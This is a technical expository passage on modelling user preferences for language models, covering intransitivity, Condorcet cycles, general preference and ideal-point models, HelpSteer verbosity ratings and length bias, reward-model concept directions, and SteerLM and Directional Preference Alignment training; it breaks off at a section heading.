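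In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) described a reasonable-looking rule that produces cyclic preferences. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but treats a difference of three IQ points or less as noise. When the difference is that small, the employer hires the more experienced candidate. X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience, but Z to X on intelligence.

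To see whether people choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles, a to e. From a to e, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, both in equal steps. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. He expected some people to pick the bigger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance when comparing a with e. Eighteen Harvard students took a screening test, and the eight who showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions, in which they compared each of the ten pairs 20 times.

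Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student described the rule almost exactly when interviewed, but doubted that it could lead to inconsistency. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the predicted pattern on the original set of gambles, but only 6 did on a set with larger gaps between the chances of winning.

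Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such data don't establish that anyone has cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two offered places is nearer to her classroom. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she ranks the places consistently on any one day.

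Their alternative is a mixture model, in which a person may rank the options differently on each occasion but always without a cycle. It makes a testable prediction. Whenever the person prefers A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C, which implies

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor meets this limit exactly, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's first student exceeds it for six sets of three gambles, but never by more than 0.15. With 20 choices per pair, sampling error could easily explain the excess (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated cash gambles, a second cash set with equal expected values, and prizes such as film rentals. Only one student violated the model significantly, on both cash sets, and none did on the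 non-cash prizes.

They estimate that their test would detect about 77% of violations, but this is an average over randomly drawn patterns, and the detection rate for the cycle Tversky predicted could be different. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) brings together Bayesian analyses of four replications, which compare the mixture model with a model that allows any pattern of choices. The analyses found strong evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of the participants. So some people probably have cyclic preferences over gambles designed to produce them, but they appear to be a minority.

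The dispute matters less for a preference direction than for transitivity in general. Tversky's gambles are evenly spaced in both chance and prize, so they lie on a straight line, and every direction over those two attributes ranks them either from a to e or from e to a. If the first student had been switching between directions from trial to trial, a would have beaten b about as often as it beat e, but it beat b in 15 of 20 trials and e in 3 of 20. Even if the student's preferences were transitive on every trial, they came from rankings that no direction over chance and prize can produce.

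### Cycles that come from pooling people

A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no individual's do. In Condorcet's paradox, three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, so the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) point out in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that every participant in an experiment can be transitive while the group's choices are not.

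In their paper on Directional Preference Alignment, Wang and colleagues instead use "Condorcet paradox" to mean a majority overriding a minority. This happens with the three readers of *Romeo and Juliet* summaries, but without a cycle, because their majority choices give a consistent ranking.

A Condorcet cycle can't occur among users whose preferences are directions in a space of two attributes, with angles between −45 and 0 degrees, the range that Wang and colleagues used. Because this range is less than half a circle, the preference between any two responses switches at most once as a user's angle moves across it. With an odd number of users, the majority therefore always agrees with the user whose angle is in the middle, and that user's ranking has no cycle. Among the three readers, the theatre-goer is in the middle.

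Pooling comparisons from users who care about different attributes can produce a cycle, even with only three attributes. Suppose the scores for accuracy, clarity and brevity are A (90, 30, 60), B (60, 90, 30) and C (30, 60, 90), and each of three users cares about a different attribute. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB, so a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each user still has a preference direction, and learning the three directions separately captures all three rankings. A cycle in pooled comparisons is therefore weak evidence against linear preferences.

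### A score for each pair of responses

If cycles are real, a model needs something other than a score for each response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which computes a score for each pair. It first gives every response an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns. In two dimensions, the score of a response at (a₁, a₂) against one at (b₁, b₂) is

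a₂b₁ − a₁b₂.

The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the function σ turns the score into a probability. If both embeddings have length one and lie at angles θᵢ and θⱼ, the score is sin(θᵢ − θⱼ). Unlike the angle of a preference direction, which describes a user, these angles describe responses.

If A is at 0 degrees, B at 240 and C at 120, then A against B scores sin(−240°) = 0.87, B against C scores sin(120°) = 0.87, and C against A scores sin(120°) = 0.87. Each response beats the next with a probability of 70%, and multiplying the scores by a large enough constant brings this arbitrarily close to 100%. A cycle requires responses on all sides of the circle, because the model ranks responses by angle if they all fit within less than half a turn. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where embeddings have the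 form (1, s), with s being a response's ordinary score, and the formula reduces to the difference between the two scores.

Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings with 2k dimensions can reproduce any table of pairwise scores among k responses, as long as swapping two responses reverses the sign of their score. In the proof, half of each embedding identifies the response, and the other half lists its scores against the other responses, each divided by two. The skew-symmetric product of two embeddings combines the two relevant half-scores into the score for that pair. The embeddings are therefore a lookup table that grows with the number of responses. The theorem guarantees that suitable embeddings exist, but it doesn't imply that small ones will predict comparisons the model hasn't seen.

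Zhang and colleagues used two to eight dimensions. On four sets of cyclic comparisons, their General Preference Model was right every time, while a Bradley–Terry reward model was right 50% to 63% of the time. Any single score gets at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, so it can't do better than 67% on such cycles. But Zhang and colleagues built these cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They say another example needs no change of criterion, but they explain it by saying that some evaluators prefer B to C while others prefer C to A, so the cycle again comes from pooling different evaluators' preferences.

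The model also scored higher than a Bradley–Terry reward model on the RewardBench benchmark. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% when both started from a small Gemma model, and 91.9% against 90.6% when both started from a larger Llama model. Each RewardBench item has one better and one worse response, so the items contain no cycles, and the gain must come from the model's extra flexibility.

With more than two dimensions, the model adds up the scores from several two-dimensional planes, and the prompt sets the weight of each plane. The model can't represent differences between users, because it has no term for the person choosing.

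*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used a version with three planes to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. The paper describes the planes as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses. The method averages each response's score against the other seven in each plane, rescales the averages so that no plane dominates, and adds them up using the prompt's weights. If one plane accounts for too much of the variation during training, a controller reduces its weight.

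The trained model won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, and a correction removes the advantage of longer responses. A model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but a Bradley–Terry reward model won 41.9%. With one plane instead of three, the new method won 44.2%, so most of the gain came from the additional planes.

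Cycles are unlikely to be the reason, because averaging each response's scores against the others gives it a single number per plane, which removes any cycle. In the example with A, B and C, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount, so all three average zero and the model learns nothing from them. A more likely explanation is that separate, rescaled scores make it harder for training to exploit a single quality such as length. In their main comparison, Umer and colleagues tested one base model and used an automated judge rather than people.

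### Preferring what lies closest

An ideal-point model can represent a preference for a particular amount of an attribute, such as a medium length. It assigns each user a point p in the space of attributes, rather than a direction, and the user likes a response more the closer it lies to p. Clyde Coombs developed the idea in psychology in the 1950s. Suppose three equally helpful summaries have 50, 150 and 400 words. A linear score for length can rank them only from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest. An ideal-point model allows two more rankings, both with the 150-word summary first. It never ranks that summary last, because no length is closer to both 50 and 400 than to 150.

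The model can also rank any response first, including D from the previous section, by placing the user's ideal point on it. It still gives each response a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. In its basic form, it penalizes a summary equally for being 50 words too long or 50 words too short.

A linear preference is the limit of an ideal point that moves infinitely far away. Responses that a user likes equally lie on a circle around p, and a small piece of a very large circle looks straight. In algebra, let p = t v, a point at distance t from the origin in direction v. The negative squared distance from r to p is

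−|r − t v|² = 2t v · r − |r|² − t².

The last term is the same for every response. Dividing the other terms by 2t gives v · r − |r|²/(2t), and the second term approaches zero as t grows.

The theatre-goer's choice shows how far away "very far" can be. With direction (0.8, −0.6), B scores 32 and C scores 31. The extra term lowers B's score more, because |B|² is 6,500 and |C|² is 2,725. At t = 1,000, B scores 28.8 and C scores 29.6, so C wins. B wins only once t exceeds about 1,890, although the attributes run from 0 to 100. At shorter distances, the ideal-point model ranks C above B and the direction ranks B above C, but both still rank A last.

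PAL, which Daiwei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies ideal points to language models. It maps each response to a point in a learned space and scores the response by its distance from the user's ideal point. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, so the system learns only a few weights for each new user. In another version, the user's side of the comparison also depends on the prompt. The axes of the learned space have no names like helpfulness or verbosity, so PAL can represent preferences about qualities that nobody thought to rate, but a user can't read or set the ideal point directly.

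### Restoring linearity with new attributes

A defender of preference directions can reply that these failures come from a poor choice of attributes. If a user wants about 150 words, a developer can score each response on its distance from 150 words and give that attribute a negative weight, so that a direction represents the user's preference again.

If the developer can always add new attributes, a linear model can represent any preference without a cycle. In the extreme case, the developer could make the user's overall liking an attribute and give it all the weight. This flexibility proves little by itself, because it means no transitive set of choices can count against the model. The important question is whether a short list of attributes works for many users.

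Distance from 150 words does badly on this measure, because a user who prefers 400 words needs another attribute. The squared number of words does much better. If w is the number of words, then

−(w − 150)² = 300w − w² − 22,500,

so a user who wants 150 words has weights of 300 on w and −1 on w². A user who wants 400 words has weights of 800 and −1. One extra attribute therefore serves every preferred length. The same device turns any ideal-point model into a linear one, since the only nonlinear term in the score is |r|².

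However, adding squares and products as attributes quickly increases the number of weights. Representing a reader who wants detail only in helpful answers requires the product of helpfulness and verbosity as an attribute. Five attributes have five squares and ten pairwise products, so including them all raises the number of weights from 5 to 20. For ten attributes, the number rises from 10 to 65. A system that learns weights from a user's choices then needs more choices to learn them. Limits and vetoes are even harder to represent, because a yes-or-no attribute works only for users with the same threshold, and each user's threshold may differ.

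The direction also becomes harder to interpret. A weight of 300 on w doesn't mean that the user likes longer answers, since adding a word improves a 100-word response but makes a 200-word response worse. A user can't sensibly adjust the weight on w while ignoring w², and no response can raise one without changing the other. The weights can no longer be read as exchange rates for trade-offs the user can actually make, and that reading was much of the appeal of using directions.

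If a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single direction can represent those preferences, however many attributes the developer adds. The differences A − B, B − C, and C − A add up to zero, so no direction can have a positive dot product with all three.

### Choices that fit no score

A user's recorded choices may not be linear even when their considered preferences are. The Bradley–Terry model implies that the log-odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between two scores, so the log-odds sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also uses the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, a single score can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. This condition is much stricter than having no preference cycles.

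Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but people judge them in a hurry. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority choice is therefore correct in every pair. But a Bradley–Terry reward model treats the log-odds of each choice as a difference between two scores, so the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores fits. If the model is trained on equal numbers of each comparison, it ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

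Xing explains such patterns by differences in attention. The log-odds of each choice are

η + β × (difference in real worth),

where η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response, and β measures how much of the difference people notice. In the example η is zero, while β is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. This could happen if A is dense and its merits take effort to see, whereas B's advantage over C is obvious at a glance. If β were the same for every pair and η zero, the log-odds would cancel and a score would fit.

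A near 50–50 split between two responses can mean that they are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing proves that worth, attention and defaults can't be separated using choice data without further assumptions. A direction may therefore fit a user's choices well because it captures what is easy to notice, and it may fit poorly even if the user's considered preferences are linear.

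Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous models, fail the loop test. Xing used 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no score can represent made up 4.2% of their total variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling error (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The misfit is small, and its cause is uncertain. The votes pool many people and prompts, and pooling can break the loop condition even if every voter follows a fixed score. The test therefore rejects a single score shared by all users, but it doesn't rule out a separate direction for each user.

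Response times can help separate a close choice from an inattentive one. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two bars was nearer to a target angle, so the correct answer and its margin were known. The people differed sixfold in how strongly the same margin affected their choices. A choice carried almost no information about the size of the margin, but response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the easiest comparisons. Platforms that collect ratings of language models usually record decision times, so developers could try the same approach, although they would have to allow for longer responses taking more time to read.

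## Whether helpfulness and verbosity are separate axes in rating data

The summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* came with helpfulness and verbosity scores, but a real reward model's scores imitate ratings from people or AI models. If those raters call wordy answers helpful because they are wordy, the helpfulness axis partly measures verbosity.

### Where the scores come from

Directional Preference Alignment takes its verbosity scores from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The Wang cited here is Zhilin Wang, who also led HelpSteer's successors, not Haoxiang Wang, who led Directional Preference Alignment. An NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, many of which asked for a summary, a rewrite or a fact from a given text. About 200 contractors in the United States then rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness,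 coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each response had one rater, who judged it without comparing it to the others. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes but changed the procedure. At least three people rated each response, and each rater saw the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which makes the ratings of the two responses easier to compare. Stronger models wrote most of the responses, and the average length rose from about 500 characters to 1,500. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

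In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters. They collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated the four responses together, with a written reason for each score. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on verbosity.

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues combined UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, so their helpfulness and verbosity scores come from different judges who read different responses. The helpfulness score is the average of GPT-4's four ratings, and the verbosity score is based on HelpSteer's human ratings. They trained one reward model on both and used it to fill in the missing ratings, so the verbosity score of every UltraFeedback response is a prediction based on human ratings of HelpSteer's responses.

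### How closely the attributes move together

The HelpSteer papers report how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness. The HelpSteer2 paper also reports how closely raters agreed, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 | Agreement in HelpSteer2, first collection | Agreement in HelpSteer2, final data |
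|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

If the ratings for each attribute are written as a vector with one entry per response and centred on their average, the correlation between two attributes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Helpfulness and verbosity are about 75 degrees apart in HelpSteer and 87 degrees apart, or almost perpendicular, in HelpSteer2. Helpfulness and correctness are only 19 degrees apart in HelpSteer2. This evidence supports separate sliders for helpfulness and verbosity, but a correctness slider would nearly duplicate the helpfulness one.

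Zhilin Wang and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.26 to 0.06 to raters who were less influenced by verbosity. They may be right, but the prompts, the models and the rating procedure also changed. Extra text is also less likely to add something missing when the typical answer is already three times as long.

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so two attributes can be related even when their correlation is near zero. For example, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity could be near zero if medium-length answers were the most helpful and both very short and very long ones were worse.

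Pooling prompts can also hide a relationship. Suppose an easy prompt receives two answers with (helpfulness, verbosity) ratings of (3, 1) and (4, 2), and a hard prompt receives answers rated (1, 3) and (2, 4). The wordier answer to each prompt is more helpful, yet the correlation over all four answers is −0.6. A user chooses among answers to one prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more than the pooled one. One could measure it directly in HelpSteer2 by comparing the difference in helpfulness between the two answers to each prompt with their difference in verbosity.

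### Agreement and discarded taste

Random error in the ratings weakens correlations, but it can't explain a correlation as low as 0.06. If the final agreement scores measure reliability, the standard correction divides 0.06 by √(0.79 × 0.55), which gives only 0.09.

The improvement in agreement came partly from clearer instructions and partly from discarding ratings. NVIDIA's team removed raters who often disagreed with others, kept the three ratings closest to each other when a response had up to five, and dropped prompts where the remaining helpfulness ratings for a response differed by more than two points. They excluded about half of all annotations. This filtering makes sense for a reward model that represents an average user, since much disagreement comes from carelessness or misunderstanding. But they acknowledge that some of it reflects personal preference, which a preference direction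 is meant to capture.

For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing among win, tie and loss would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore matched a student's choice about as often as another student did. But the test measured agreement only on overall choices, not on separate ratings for honesty or helpfulness.

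### Rated verbosity is not word count

HelpSteer's raters judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, so a short answer can score higher than a longer answer to a different prompt. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity, and an eight-word sentence gets 2. In another example, the user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and a 28-word answer gets only 1.

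A low verbosity rating means that an answer is short for its task, which suits a user who dislikes padding. But a short answer to a large task can still take ten minutes to read, so a user who has only two minutes needs an attribute based on word count.

The guidelines also give an especially long answer a 4 for verbosity, whether the length comes from repetition or rich detail. The student preparing for an exam wants the detail without the repetition, but a single weight on verbosity has to reward both or penalise both. Other attributes partly separate the two, because coherence penalises repetition and correctness penalises missing information.

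Later researchers have used "verbosity" for different quantities. Mao and colleagues, who asked online workers to judge responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, defined it as how appropriate the length was. On that definition everyone should want more verbosity, and a user with direction (0.8, −0.6) would be asking for answers of unsuitable length. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several attributes at once, uses the HelpSteer definition but reverses its sign, so that more concise answers count as positive. Developers can account for a reversed sign if they record it, but changing the definition makes a direction's old components meaningless.

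### Verbosity bias and its corrections

Verbosity bias is the tendency of people and AI judges to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. It is hard to distinguish from a reasonable preference for detail, because longer answers often contain more relevant information. Training can amplify the bias. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's answers grew to 2.5 times their original length over repeated rounds of preference tuning. They also note that the creators of the benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench observed the bias in their GPT-4 judges.

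Length bias matters for Directional Preference Alignment because the method's helpfulness ratings came from GPT-4. Cui and colleagues warn that AI raters may favour certain response lengths. If GPT-4 favoured longer responses in UltraFeedback, a user who sets the angle to zero, for pure helpfulness, is also asking for some verbosity.

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for length after the judge has made its choices. It fits a statistical model that predicts those choices from the identity of the competing models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. If the fitted log-odds of a win are 0.8 at a model's usual length and 0.2 at equal length, the win rate falls from 69% to 55%. The adjustment removes any advantage associated with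 length, including the part that comes from useful detail. The adjusted win rate is also a poor guide to what a user who wants short answers would prefer, because it gives length zero weight instead of a negative weight.

Other corrections work inside the reward model. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains two scoring layers, or heads, on top of one network. Training pushes one head to correlate with response length, the other not to, and their sum to predict people's choices. The developer then discards the length head and tunes the language model with the other. Directional Preference Alignment also scores verbosity separately, but it keeps that score and lets the user set its weight.

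Zhilin Wang and colleagues likewise argue that predicting verbosity as its own attribute helps a reward model separate it from quality. For their 70-billion-parameter model, the weights that best reproduced the correct choices on RewardBench were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Verbosity correlates slightly positively with helpfulness in their data, but it lowers a response's overall score when the other four scores are held fixed.

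A third approach subtracts verbosity from the other scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a reward model that scores 19 attributes, including verbosity. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, with the multiple chosen so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses.

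Researchers continued to use length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026, as Umer and colleagues did for their three-plane preference model. NVIDIA moved part of the correction for length into its instructions for raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions choose between pairs of responses. NVIDIA told these raters that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on their choice. They were to treat irrelevant detail as a fault of clarity and missing information as a fault of correctness, and to lean slightly towards the shorter response when two seemed tied. Even so, 31.2% of the raters' written reasons contain a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". Some of these reasons may follow the instructions, since a rater can call an answer thorough because it is complete. The percentage also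 doesn't measure how often length changed a rater's choice.

Length had almost no overall effect on choices in Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that, across 66,540 pairs of responses, word count predicted the chosen response 50.8% of the time and character count 49.6%, where chance would give 50%.

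They conclude that length doesn't predict preference, which is true of the pooled data but may not be of individuals. If half the users chose the longer response 80% of the time and the other half chose the shorter one 80% of the time, word count would also predict only 50% of the pooled choices correctly. A general preference for medium-length answers could have the same effect. The result is good evidence against a strong shared bias towards longer answers in this dataset, but weaker evidence against individual preferences about length. However, in the same paper, fitting users separately didn't reliably improve prediction.

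### Named concepts inside a reward model

Attributes also correspond to directions in a reward model's activations. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues studied turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and its score is the dot product of that list with a fixed vector. To find a direction for a concept such as confidence, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses meant to differ only in that concept. They then averaged the lists for each side of the pairs and subtracted one average from the other, as in making a steering vector.

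They did this for eleven concepts: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, repetition, factuality, sycophancy, safety, values and creativity. They then measured how many distinct directions these amount to using the effective rank, which is computed from how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the dimensions it occupies. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 2, and two identical ones have a rank of 1. The eleven concepts together have an effective rank of 3.48, and five concepts related to quality together have 1.54.

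The directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so they are about 11 degrees apart. If a user asked for more safety and less of "values", the two requests would mostly cancel out, leaving only the difference between the directions, which is a fifth as long as either one.

Part of the overlap probably comes from a general sense of quality. Nine of the eleven directions have a cosine of at least 0.36 in absolute value with the vector that produces the reward model's score, compared with typically about 0.016 for two random directions in a space this large. When a language model writes a safer or more factual response, the response may also differ in other ways that raise its score, and the subtraction picks up all of these differences.

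The directions also depend on which model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for six of the concepts and compared the resulting directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |

For repetition, the cosine between the two models' directions was negative (−0.248), although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of one model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. The two models' directions are 104 degrees apart, which is closer to perpendicular than to opposite. But a developer who used the first model's direction to reduce repetition would slightly increase repetition as defined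 by the second model's examples.

Two directions with a low cosine can still rank responses similarly. The shared scoring direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to a sample of 200 Community Alignment users has a cosine of only 0.05 with the reward model's own vector, yet the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.75. This happens because real responses don't vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Comparing the two repetition directions' scores on the same ordinary responses would therefore be a better test than their cosine. Verbosity wasn't among the eleven concepts, so it is unknown whether its direction would stay stable if a different writer produced the examples.

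### How leaning axes change a stated trade-off

If two attributes are correlated, a developer can leave the scores as they are or remove the overlap, and the same direction then means different things. Suppose the developer replaces helpfulness h with h − λb, where b is verbosity, as in the subtraction method above. A user with direction (v₁, v₂) now scores each response by

v₁(h − λb) + v₂b = v₁h + (v₂ − λv₁)b.

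The correction therefore moves the preference direction of every user who wants helpfulness further away from verbosity, whether or not that user wants less verbosity. To remove an ordinary correlation, λ must equal the correlation times the ratio of the two attributes' standard deviations, which is 0.27 with HelpSteer's published figures and 0.10 with HelpSteer2's.

A λ of 0.27 changes the helpfulness scores of summaries A, B and C from 80, 70 and 50 to 57.1, 59.2 and 46.0. A user who asks for pure helpfulness now gets B instead of A, and the theatre-goer, whose direction is (0.8, −0.6), gets C instead of B. With a λ of 0.10, the first user gets A again, while the theatre-goer still gets C. These changes come only from λ, since the users' preferences and the summaries stay the same.

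Neither version is correct for everybody. If GPT-4 gave A a high mark for its length, subtracting verbosity corrects the score. If A is more helpful because it covers more of the play, subtracting it removes something the user wanted. A correlation can't distinguish the two cases, but raters could by comparing responses with the same content and different amounts of padding.

When attributes overlap almost completely, their individual weights lose their meaning, even though the ranking may be stable. With helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 rank most responses in the same order as weights of 0.2 and 0.8, provided the attributes have similar spreads, as they do in HelpSteer2. A user's choices then reveal roughly the sum of the two weights, so the data barely support a claim that someone values helpfulness four times as much as correctness.

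In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and verbosity can each vary while the other stays nearly fixed. How much helpfulness offsets a given change in verbosity still depends on who rated the responses, what they took "verbosity" to mean, and whether the developer subtracted the overlap between the two ratings. A developer who changes any of these when retraining the reward model needs to convert users' saved preference directions or ask users for them again.

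## Training a model to follow a given direction

A direction can rank existing summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*, but someone who asks a chatbot for a summary needs the model to write one. The student, the theatre-goer and the hurried reader should get different summaries when they ask the same question. Developers have taught models to do this by including the user's preferences in the training prompts, first as target scores and later as directions.

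### Asking for target scores

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used target scores. They started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had rated responses on 13 attributes. They kept seven of these, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and rescaled the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9.

They first trained a rating model to predict these numbers from a prompt and a response, then used it to label all the training conversations, including many from HH-RLHF, which has no such ratings. Next, a writing model learned to reproduce each response when given the prompt and the labels, for example quality 6, humour 9 and toxicity 0. Finally, the writing model answered prompts with quality set to 9, and the rating model scored the answers. The writing model then trained on those answers, labelled with the scores they received rather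 than the scores requested.

Because every response has its own labels, poor responses are useful too. The model can learn what humour 0 looks like from a dull answer with that label. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, a 43-billion-parameter model tuned without labels earned 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. Twelve volunteers also ranked the full method ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, although its answers were longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193.

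Those tests held quality and helpfulness at 9, so they show little about steering. The steering tests were much smaller. On 100 prompts written to provoke offensive replies, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased an automatic toxicity score only from 0.063 to 0.104, out of a maximum of 1. The humour setting had an abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humour 9 but said it didn't know any at humour 6 or lower.

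Haoxiang Wang and colleagues object that a user can request a combination of scores that no response has, such as A's helpfulness with C's brevity. If the training data contain nothing like that for a comparable prompt, the model has no examples showing which score to sacrifice. It may write something like A, something like C, or something worse than both. A direction avoids this problem because it specifies how much of one attribute the user would trade for more of another.

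Zhilin Wang and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness, that the original training doesn't enforce a match between the requested scores and the response. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y),

where a is the list of requested scores and the last factor is the reward model's probability that response y has them. This should help with requests that some response can meet. With an unattainable request, the last factor is tiny for every response, and the formula favours whichever ones the reward model considers least unlikely to have those scores. They needn't be the ones the user would choose.

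Zhilin Wang and colleagues applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a rating model that predicted nine labels. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) still used a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels as a baseline on a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

### Turning a direction into training examples

Directional Preference Alignment, from 2024, puts the direction in the prompt. The method needs a reward model that can score any response, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues built from Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. They added a layer with ten outputs, five for HelpSteer's attributes and five for UltraFeedback's, and trained it to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the recorded ratings. They then derived one helpfulness score and one verbosity score from these outputs, so the user's direction covers only those two attributes.

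Collecting good responses for many directions requires a model that already varies its writing, and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B they started with had not been trained to follow directions. They therefore trained a SteerLM model on half of UltraFeedback's prompts and used it to generate 80 responses, at various target scores, for each prompt in the other half. These responses supplied the first round of training data.

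In each later round, the procedure draws five random directions for every prompt. The current model writes 16 responses for each direction, the reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps only the response with the highest v · r. If a batch contains all four summaries, the procedure keeps A, B or C, depending on the direction. It keeps D only when no other response in the batch has a higher v · r, which is how the convex-hull limit appears in the training data.

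Each surviving response becomes a training example, with its direction written into the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's question). The model learns to predict the response word by word, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Training uses neither the 15 rejected responses nor any of the scores. If scores along a direction follow a bell curve, the best of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Learning to imitate such responses raises the model's average score, and the next round selects from these better responses.

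Haoxiang Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. Every round restarted from the original instruction-tuned model and used the half of the prompts that the sampling model hadn't trained on, to discourage memorised answers. About 15% of the training data was original UltraFeedback responses, which helped the model keep its other abilities.

The language model receives the numbers 0.8 and −0.6 as text in a prompt and learns from examples what kind of writing goes with them. The procedure doesn't build any geometry into the model. The model can plausibly fill in directions between those it has seen, but its training doesn't cover directions well outside that range.

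### Why the angles run from −45 to 0 degrees

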